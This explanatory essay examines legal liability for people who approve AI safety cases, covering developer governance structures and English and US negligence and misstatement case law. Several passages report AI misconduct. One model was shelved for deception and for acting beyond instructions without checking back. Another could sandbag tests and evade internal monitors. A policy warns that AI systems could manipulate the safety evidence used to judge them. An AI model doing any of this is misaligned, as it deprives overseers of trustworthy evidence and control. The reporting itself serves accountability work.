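# Professional liability for safety case sign-off at AI developers

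## Safety cases, sign-off and degrees of fault

Professional liability is the legal responsibility of people who do skilled work for the harm they cause when they do it badly. It has long applied to surgeons, auditors and structural engineers. Developers of advanced AI now ask some of their own staff to make a comparable judgement by reading a long document about a model's dangers and recording a decision that the model is safe enough. If the decision proves wrong and people are harmed, they may sue the company, the individual who approved the model, or both, and whoever has to pay will seek the money from an insurer. The most relevant laws are those of England and the United States, chiefly California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, and Delaware, where many of them incorporate. Courts in both countries have said little about AI approvals, so lawyers argue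 largely by analogy from older professions.

In its fullest form, the document is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting safety goals, and left the operator, who knew the plant best, to work out how to meet those goals and to argue that it had. Sign-off is a recorded decision by a person or body that a safety case is good enough for a stated step, such as release. The signer is the individual who gives it, alone or as a member of a committee.

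### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objective, argument and evidence. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a chat model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and relies on filters that check each exchange and block the dangerous ones.

The scope fixes the conditions under which the case holds: this version of the model, with the filters running, open for one year to paying customers and to the contractors who rate its answers. The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in ten million, per year, on the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument then breaks the objective into smaller claims, namely that the filters stop nearly every request that matters, that they run on every route to the model, and that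 the few people able to get round them would gain little from the model's help. The evidence for these claims consists of results from testers who tried to defeat the filters, logs of the filters at work, and experts' estimates of what an attacker would need. Without the argument, the developer has test results but no stated reason to think them sufficient. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, who must start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

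The example relies on safeguards, but most early AI safety cases make a simpler "inability" argument, that the model is not capable of serious harm. That argument stops holding as models become more capable, and Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting the arguments that would replace it. Signers may therefore have to make harder judgements on weaker evidence as the potential harm grows.

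### How AI risk documents measure up

Developers already do part of this work in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, tests and test results. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain an inability argument, but it is implicit, and a full safety case would also have to justify the limits against which the developer measured the model.

A risk report, a developer's own assessment of the dangers of its models, comes closer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. The main difference from a safety case is timing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), the company issues a risk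 report every three to six months, not at each launch. The report covers all models on public release at a given date and some internal ones. A significantly more capable model gets a separate analysis. Someone who signs a risk report may therefore be approving an account of models that customers have been using for months, and a claimant looking for the decision to put one of them on sale may have to look elsewhere.

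Google DeepMind has published an explicit safety case in which it argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised its clarity but identified gaps. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They found no explanation of what would make the case lapse, and they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research. This last gap is the most serious for liability, because someone who approved the case only as research did not approve the model's release.

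Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in older industries, make a more basic complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests at the point of deployment, whereas an aircraft manufacturer would argue from decisions made throughout design. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a form to rubber-stamp. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute support the method, but concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether the method suits a technology that changes so quickly. Because the methods are immature, a claimant in a lawsuit will struggle to show what a competent signer would have done differently, but a signer who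 knew how unreliable the methods were has less excuse for relying on them.

### Four acts that pass for sign-off

Informally, "signing off" can mean writing the safety case, reviewing it for mistakes, approving it as good enough, or authorising the release. Companies divide these tasks differently. In Buhl, Hilton and colleagues' scheme, a writer sends the case to a red team, which attacks it and passes what survives to a decision-maker. Google DeepMind allows external and large internal deployments only after a governance body has found the safety case adequate, according to a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). At Anthropic, experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it, then the same two executives judge its adequacy and decide on deployment.

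Each act carries a different responsibility. The writer answers for the facts and for what the case leaves out. A reviewer can answer only for what they had the chance to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a review of part of Anthropic's August report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The reviewers worked from the report alone, called their review relatively lightweight, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company redacted nothing. It would be a mistake to read such a review as an approval.

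The approver judges the argument, and the person who authorises release decides whether to run the risk. Their decisions can diverge even when both are careful. If the approver in the example accepts a case for a filtered model, and a product manager opens access without the filter a month later, the approval was still right, but the release went beyond its scope.

### The ladder of fault

In August 2026 Anthropic corrected its February risk report, raising its rating of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low". The report had not considered the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the company's models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters did not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and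 logging. About 50,000 people had access. The article does not accuse anyone of legal fault.

This version of the invented example has a similar gap. The signer has approved a safety case that claims the filters run on every route, but a setting has turned them off for contractors. One contractor uses the model's help to make a toxin that kills people. In the table below, only the signer's knowledge and conduct vary.

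| Degree of fault | Meaning | What the signer knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Error without negligence | A wrong approval by someone who took reasonable care | Asked whether the filters covered every route and saw a test of each. The test had a flaw that no reasonable check would have exposed. |
| Negligence | Failure to take the care the law requires | Believed the claim. Saw contractors on the list of users but never asked whether anyone had tested their route, as a reasonable signer would have. |
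| Gross negligence | Lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from ordinary care | Believed the claim because a colleague sounded confident. Approved the case without opening it. |
| Recklessness | Knowingly taking an unjustified risk, or not caring whether a statement is true | Had an engineer's warning that the contractors' route might have no filter. A check would have taken a day. Approved at once to keep the launch date. |
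| Fraud | A false statement, made knowingly or without belief in its truth, for others to rely on | Had seen logs proving that the filters were off. Certified that they ran everywhere, so that a customer would buy. |

The deaths are the same in every row, so a court cannot infer the degree of fault from the outcome. A sound conclusion can also rest on a poor safety case. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February finding that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Among other problems, the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

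A signer who sincerely believed the safety case was sound can still be at fault. The signers in the first three rows all believed this and made honest errors, but only one escapes blame. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer's badly built hayrick caught fire and burned a neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, but the court rejected good faith as the test of negligence and held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man. For skilled work, a court may look instead to accepted practice in the profession, and the choice between those tests can decide a case.

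Gross negligence has the least settled definition of the degrees of fault. The table uses California's definition, which the state's Supreme Court restated in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). In cases about company directors, Delaware judges require the more serious fault of reckless indifference or conduct outside the bounds of reason, which brings the term close to recklessness. English civil law has no separate wrong of gross negligence, and one Victorian judge, Baron Rolfe, dismissed it as ordinary negligence with "a vituperative epithet". The phrase matters there mainly when the parties to a contract have used it.

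Recklessness can become fraud when the signer makes a statement to someone else. In the leading English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed official consent, which the directors honestly believed was a formality, but it never got consent for most of the line. The House of Lords cleared them of deceit, because fraud requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, does not believe, or makes without caring whether it is true. California law also accepts reckless disregard for the truth instead of knowledge. The signer who ignored the engineer's warning was therefore reckless in approving the case, and may commit fraud by then assuring a customer that the filters run everywhere. The customer would still have to show that they relied on the assurance and suffered a loss as a result.

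### What a negligence claim needs

Carelessness alone gives nobody a right to compensation. A claimant in negligence must prove four elements:

- Duty: the law required the defendant to take care to protect the claimant from this kind of harm.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than that.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and followed from it closely enough for the law to hold the defendant answerable.
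- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates, such as injury or ruined property.

Anthropic's filter gap shows how much liability can depend on damage. According to The Next Web, the company had a Claude model search the contractors' side of every exchange, and staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. If that is right, nobody outside the company has a loss to sue over, even if someone was careless.

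Causation is harder to prove when different people approve the safety case and decide to release the model, because a careless approver can argue that the executives would have launched it anyway. The safety case is itself evidence of whether the signer breached their duty. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases after the event to judge whether a developer was negligent, and a claimant's lawyer could do the same. The document records what information the signer had, which will help a signer who asked good questions and recorded the answers.

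### Liability and other kinds of accountability

Legal liability of this kind is civil, so a court orders the defendant to pay if the claim is proved more likely true than not. Employers judge their own staff separately. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and undertakes to investigate reports that staff have departed from it and to brief its board on them every quarter. A signer who broke such a policy but harmed no one might lose their job without owing damages. A signer could also be negligent despite following every step, because a court does not have to accept that the company's procedure was careful enough.

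Professional discipline depends on a body that can exclude people from the profession. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence even if no patient has sued. No equivalent body licenses people to approve AI safety cases. A signer who is also a licensed engineer or lawyer still answers to the body that granted that licence.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences also require intent, knowledge or recklessness. For an honest signer, the important exception in English law is manslaughter by gross negligence. The House of Lords confirmed that offence in 1994 when it upheld the conviction of John Adomako, an anaesthetist who had failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. But in 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had missed signs of a fatal condition in a boy because she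 did not properly examine the back of his eyes. The court held that the prosecution had to show an obvious and serious risk of death based on what she actually knew, not what a proper examination would have told her. On that reasoning, never opening the safety case might protect a signer from a manslaughter conviction, even though it makes the civil claim strong.

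## Who approves a safety case inside an AI developer

Someone harmed by a model can sue the company without knowing who approved the model, but must identify the signer to sue that person. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies, the chief executive, not the specialists who write the analysis, makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide, while Meta and xAI disclose less. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a framework of this kind. The companies wrote these policies themselves and revise them often, so a court would need the version in force on the day of the decision.

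### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and thin evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy or develop as a result. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

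Sending the criticism along with the report affects liability because the recipients cannot easily plead ignorance of it. If a colleague in the invented example had written that nobody had tested the contractors' route, both signers would have had that comment when they decided, and the directors would have received it soon afterwards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is probably the closest thing to a designated signer at a large developer. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, oversees the resources devoted to the policy, receives reports of breaches and settles questions of interpretation. The policy does not name the officer, but Anthropic has announced appointments. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish,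 another co-founder.

The officer's power to approve deployments matters most between risk reports because the procedure of drafting, criticism and joint approval, as written, applies only to those reports, and not to the separate analysis of a significantly more capable model. The officer's general duty is therefore the clearest link between a launch in that period and an identifiable person. The next risk report must also discuss whether certain internal deployments made since the last one still seem reasonable in light of new information, and a claimant's lawyer would look to that discussion first for evidence.

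The board and the Trust must approve a report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a company's models add to what other developers' models already pose. If three rival models on sale could already help someone make a toxin, Anthropic might argue that releasing a fourth would change little. Developers could use one careless competitor to justify many releases this way, so it makes sense to require more people to approve. But whether the analysis played a "major" role is a matter of judgement, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise have the final say, is responsible for interpreting the policy.

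The Trust cannot veto an ordinary report. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must carry out any review the Trust requests. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the company has redacted so much that the public cannot judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict will normally arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its conclusions were right.

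The executives now have more discretion than they did under the original policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. A signer applying that rule could be wrong about whether the protections were adequate. Under version 3, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a claimant has much less to measure that judgement against.

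### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, divides the work of a safety case between two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the test results that help show whether a model has crossed one of two danger thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains.

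Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for further testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. It cannot block a release, and under the framework it has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group.

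The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person may have decided a recommendation that looks collective. Sandhini Agarwal was the chair in 2025, but the role rotates, so a claimant would have to establish who held it on the relevant date.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, ranks above the executives. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Under the framework published two months later, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Directors can therefore stop a release, but only if they hear about a problem in time.

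OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators and published in May 2026, refers readers to the same decision-making rules, so those rules were evidently still in force then. OpenAI also commits in the document to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found no such conditions in it.

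The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how little of this process outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later. Both documents present the judgement throughout as what "we" believe, and neither identifies an approver.

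OpenAI also had not published a standard for that approver to apply. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would suffice, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was still promising a revision. It then described the safeguards such a model needs in the same announcement that declared Astra ready. An internal standard may well have existed earlier. If Astra's approval ever came before a court, the date of that standard would matter, because a test written after the results are known is weak evidence of care.

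### Changes to the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed protections against them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff are now responsible for different risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

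Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the chief executive decided what to do about it. TNW argues that a named team used to be responsible for deciding whether a model had become too dangerous, and that OpenAI has not identified who is responsible now. This overstates the team's old role. OpenAI's published rules on approval stayed the same when the team changed.

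The change is more likely to affect the drafting. A single team can notice that the biological assessment relies on a filter that, according to the cybersecurity assessment, the model could switch off. With separate specialists, someone must be assigned to compare the two assessments, and Jain is the obvious candidate because all the specialists report to Jain. But TNW points out that warnings sent to a central safety team can be filed and forgotten, whereas specialists working beside the engineers may understand the systems better.

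That August OpenAI disclosed that it had slowed development of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did not say who made the decision, but it was more specific about emergencies during training and testing. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. Those employees have a clearer duty to stop an experiment than anyone below the chief executive has to stop a release.

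### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

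Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether Altman or a designee made it. The framework may not have governed the decision at all, because its thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, whereas Jain objected to the model's honesty and its respect for instructions. OpenAI had already said in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework.

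Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's process can lead to a refusal close to a launch date. It has little legal importance here that the decision-maker is unnamed, because a model cannot injure customers who never receive it, but it would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had approved the model and someone had been hurt.

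### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind requires a governance body to find the safety case adequate but does not specify which body. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company has publicly identified Shane Legg, a co-founder, as leader of the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework which council approved a particular model or how its members voted.

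Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, leaves approval to an unnamed leadership team, which can ask for more testing or stronger protections before approving a model. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The owner is responsible for reducing that risk, which is a different job from deciding that a model is safe enough to release.

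The table compares the published arrangements. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI it uses the 2025 documents.

| Developer | Who drafts | Who challenges | Who approves | Who can stop a release | Is an individual named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal subject experts | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The two executives; the board through its general powers | Two offices, whose holders are publicly known |
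| OpenAI | Internal teams | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The same person; the board or its safety committee | One office, but a designated person may be unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | A governance council | The council, by withholding approval | No, though some council leaders are known |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Internal reviewers | A leadership team | The same team | No |
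| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Risk owners, without names |

### What the EU and the White House ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth safety commitment covers responsibility for "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Signatories must define four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

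A company can satisfy the commitment by following a model structure. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. Executives who run research or product development manage the risks their own work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or products. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance.

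This commitment in the Code comes closer than any of the companies' own policies to separating the person who checks a model from the person who wants to sell it, but it does not require an individual to sign each release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which includes this commitment, and Meta declined to sign.

OpenAI's public account of how it meets the commitment assigns responsibility mainly to companies. Its Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on advanced AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. The directors of the Irish company oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive in California decides whether to release a model. The Irish directors could therefore be held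 accountable for overseeing a decision made in another company. The public document summarizes what OpenAI has written for the EU, and the full version may assign duties to particular people.

In the United States, the White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026 also provides for a board committee. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a committee does not by itself settle who signs the safety case. The company already had one when it published the 2025 framework, which left release decisions with the chief executive. A committee does make it harder for directors to deny responsibility for safety.

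### Decisions by committee

Suppose a council of five approves the filtered model in the invented example. One member has seen the list of users and knows that it includes contractors. Another has read the test results and knows that they cover only paying customers. Neither has both facts, and the other three have relied on their colleagues. Together the five knew enough to see that the tests left out contractors, but it is hard to say which of them was careless.

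The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Records can help, and OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework to documenting the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. A court would learn much more from minutes that also showed who raised what, and who disagreed, than from a bare statement that the group approved.

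Approval is easier to trace at Anthropic because only two people decide, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The policy does not cover what happens if they disagree. If "the CEO and RSO" must agree, either can stop a release. If the CEO can overrule the RSO, the second signature adds little protection, and an RSO who objected would need proof of the objection.

### Approvers with a commercial stake

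A chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. Anthropic recognises this kind of conflict when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals and their superiors must also have no close personal relationships with anyone there. No such rule applies to the two executives who approve the report. Both people known to have served as Responsible Scaling Officer were co-founders. One of them, Kaplan, was also chief science officer, a post closely tied to research. The EU Code's model structure keeps that kind of responsibility away from the executive who monitors risk, though Anthropic could still satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone else.

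The Safety Advisory Group has a different weakness. Its members do not make the final decision, but the leadership they advise appoints them, and they need reappointment after a year. TNW reports that OpenAI was preparing to go public when it reorganised its safety work. A company in that position has reasons to keep its launches on schedule.

At both companies, the chief executive ends up both deciding whether to launch and judging whether the safety case is sound. There are good arguments for giving executives the launch decision. They control the budget, they can delay a product without asking anyone's permission, and a catastrophe would ruin them too. A specialist with no commercial role might also refuse every release, since specialists get blamed for a bad release and get no credit for a useful one. These are weaker reasons for letting executives judge the safety case as well.

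### Approving from a summary

Senior approvers cannot rerun the tests, so they depend on what other people choose to tell them. Anthropic's two signers receive the whole risk report and the criticism of it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the underlying reports, then sends leadership a recommendation and explains why. OpenAI's framework does not require the chief executive to read the Safeguards Report.

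An accurate summary of test results can still omit information that an approver needs. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the model as its most aligned to date. It also reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An approver told only that the new model is much better would not learn that about one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals. With the figure, the approver can ask how many of those attempts OpenAI's separate filters would have caught. Because OpenAI has those filters, the figure alone does not show that the release was unsafe.

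Some conclusions cannot be expressed as a number. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than it would like. Whoever approves such a finding relies on the judgement of the staff who made it, and needs to know how many of them disagreed.

### Evidence produced by AI systems

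Developers increasingly use AI models to test and monitor other models. When OpenAI's detectors flag something suspicious during training, automated investigators examine the model's behavior before staff receive an alert. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Anthropic used Claude to search for misuse by its contractors. People could not read that much material in a reasonable time, so without models most of it would often go unread.

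In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely inside a developer could manipulate the evidence people use to assess their safety. For models that can automate research, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful analysis of whether key evidence is suspect. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

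OpenAI has found some of the abilities that would make this possible. According to the safety overview, when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, and in other tests it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's response to deliberate underperformance is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume that the model is more capable than its scores suggest.

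An approver who has read those findings is on notice that a clean result may be weaker evidence than it appears. They could reasonably ask which parts of the safety case rest on an AI system's work, whether a person checked a sample, and whether the model under assessment, or a closely related model, did the checking. In November 2026, OpenAI began to bring in outside help with questions of this kind. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

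## When an employee who signs can be sued personally

English and American law both start from the rule that employees are personally liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) they commit at work, which someone who approves a safety case for an employer may not realize. Under section 7.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, the employee is liable to the person harmed even if the employee was simply doing the job. The employer is usually liable too, but that does not release the employee. In England, *Negligent misstatement* (1998), a legal note about company directors, takes it as given that agents are liable for their own negligence on their principal's business. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) that directors have no special exemption from the ordinary rules of tort.

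Claimants seldom sue the employee when the company can pay. They are more likely to when the company is insolvent or has protected itself by contract. In *Adler v Dickson* (1954), a passenger boarding the liner *Himalaya* fell from an insecure gangway. Her ticket excluded the shipping company's liability, so she sued the ship's master and boatswain, and the Court of Appeal held that the ticket did not protect them. Carriers responded by extending their exclusions to their staff. English law no longer lets a business exclude liability for negligently injuring someone, but limits on financial claims are still common. If an AI developer's terms of service limit only its own liability, they do not protect the employees who sign its safety cases.

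However, the employee must have committed a tort of their own, which in negligence requires breaching a duty to the person harmed. A signer who does too little work on a task set by the chief executive has failed the company, but has not necessarily breached a duty to anyone outside it. Courts consider how careful the signer had to be only after finding that the signer owed the claimant a duty.

### The surveyor who signed

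In the English case closest to a sign-off, a house buyer sued the employee who had signed a valuation report. In June 1992 a mortgage lender asked a firm of surveyors to value a house in Falmouth, for a fee of £70. John Babb, the salaried manager of the firm's Plymouth branch, inspected the house, valued it at the purchase price of £47,500 and signed the report with his professional qualifications. He mentioned some cracks but did not report that part of the building had settled. The buyers, Diana Merrett and her mother, received a copy without his name or the firm's. The firm's owner later went bankrupt and the trustee in bankruptcy cancelled the firm's insurance, so Merrett sued Babb, who had no cover for the claim.

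In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held by two to one that Babb, an employed valuer, was personally liable for £14,500, the difference between the value of the house as he had described it and its actual value. Lord Justice May reasoned that Babb was a professional who knew the buyers would rely on his skill, and that it made no difference who employed him. May also gave weight to the fact that Babb had signed, in his own name, a certificate on the lender's form that the valuer was not legally disqualified from making the report. Mr Justice Wilson thought that if the two buyers had been asked, just before they signed the contract, whose judgement they were relying on, they would have named whichever valuer wrote the report, and might not have cared that he was somebody's employee.

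Lord Justice Aldous dissented because he thought Merrett could not reasonably have relied on Babb to take personal responsibility. She had never met Babb or seen his name, and the lender had engaged and paid the firm.

No professional body licenses the people who sign AI safety cases, but the lack of a licence might not protect them, because May doubted that the duty of care was confined to people with formal qualifications. *Surveyor held to owe duty of care to purchaser*, in Building Law Monthly, concluded that employed surveyors were vulnerable to personal claims, especially when they signed the original report.

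Later courts have read *Merrett* narrowly. Estates Gazette's *Attention to duty* describes a ruling from July 2001, five months after *Merrett*, that a lender could sue a valuation company but not its individual director. Two more claims failed in 2014, according to Wright Hassall's *Courts dismiss two Merrett v Babb type professional negligence claims*. In one, the buyer was paying £750,000, so he was well outside the class of modest purchasers the *Merrett* judges had wanted to protect. He also still had claims against the surveyor's employer, a limited company whose separate legal identity the court was unwilling to ignore. In the other, the judge dismissed the claim even though the employer was insolvent and uninsured. Post's *Surveyors' duty of care* adds another case, *Bush v Summit Advances*, that cut back personal liability. AI developers are companies, and many of their customers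 are businesses with lawyers, so *Merrett* is a weaker precedent for a customer who has lost money than it first appears.

### The director who did not take personal responsibility

In 1987 David Williams and Christine Reid opened a health food shop in Rugby under a franchise from Natural Life Health Foods. According to Heatherington's *Personal liability for negligent misstatements*, they decided to go ahead because of the company's brochure. The company also sent them financial projections, but their sales fell well short of these. By the time of trial the company no longer existed, so they pursued its managing director and main shareholder, Richard Mistlin. The Court of Appeal held him liable, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed that decision in *Williams v Natural Life* (1998).

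Lord Steyn asked whether Mistlin, or anyone on his behalf, had conveyed to the franchisees that he was personally taking responsibility for the advice, and whether they could reasonably have relied on that. Arrangements inside the company could not create the duty, so he looked for words or conduct between the two sides and found nothing sufficient.

Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving deployments. On Lord Steyn's reasoning, having this job does not by itself make the officer personally liable to a customer who loses money. The officer might be liable if they personally wrote to the customer to assure them that the model was safe.

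This is hard to reconcile with *Merrett*, in which Babb and the buyers had no direct contact. Lord Steyn called the earlier surveyor cases decisions on special facts and said that coherence must sometimes yield to practical justice. Giliker, in *Piercing the conceptual veil of voluntary assumption of responsibility*, objected that "practical justice" gives a trial judge little guidance. The split in *Merrett* three years later supports her objection, since Aldous applied Lord Steyn's test while the majority thought it was meant for company directors. A signer who is both a specialist and an executive could fall under either approach.

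Mistlin's protection covered only careless advice. In 2002, in a case brought by Standard Chartered Bank, the House of Lords held that a director who lied on his company's behalf was personally liable for deceit.

### Cargo and passengers

The two preceding cases concerned financial loss. English courts find a duty of care more readily when people or property are physically harmed, though they do not always find one.

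In February 1986 the *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc from South America when its hull cracked. A surveyor named Ducat inspected it for a classification society, which certifies that ships meet its own safety standards. He recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and dry-docking the ship. The owners objected, and he accepted temporary repairs instead. The ship sailed, the new welds cracked, and it sank within about a week with cargo worth more than $6 million. The shipowners settled for about $500,000, the limit of their liability, and the cargo owners sued the society for the rest.

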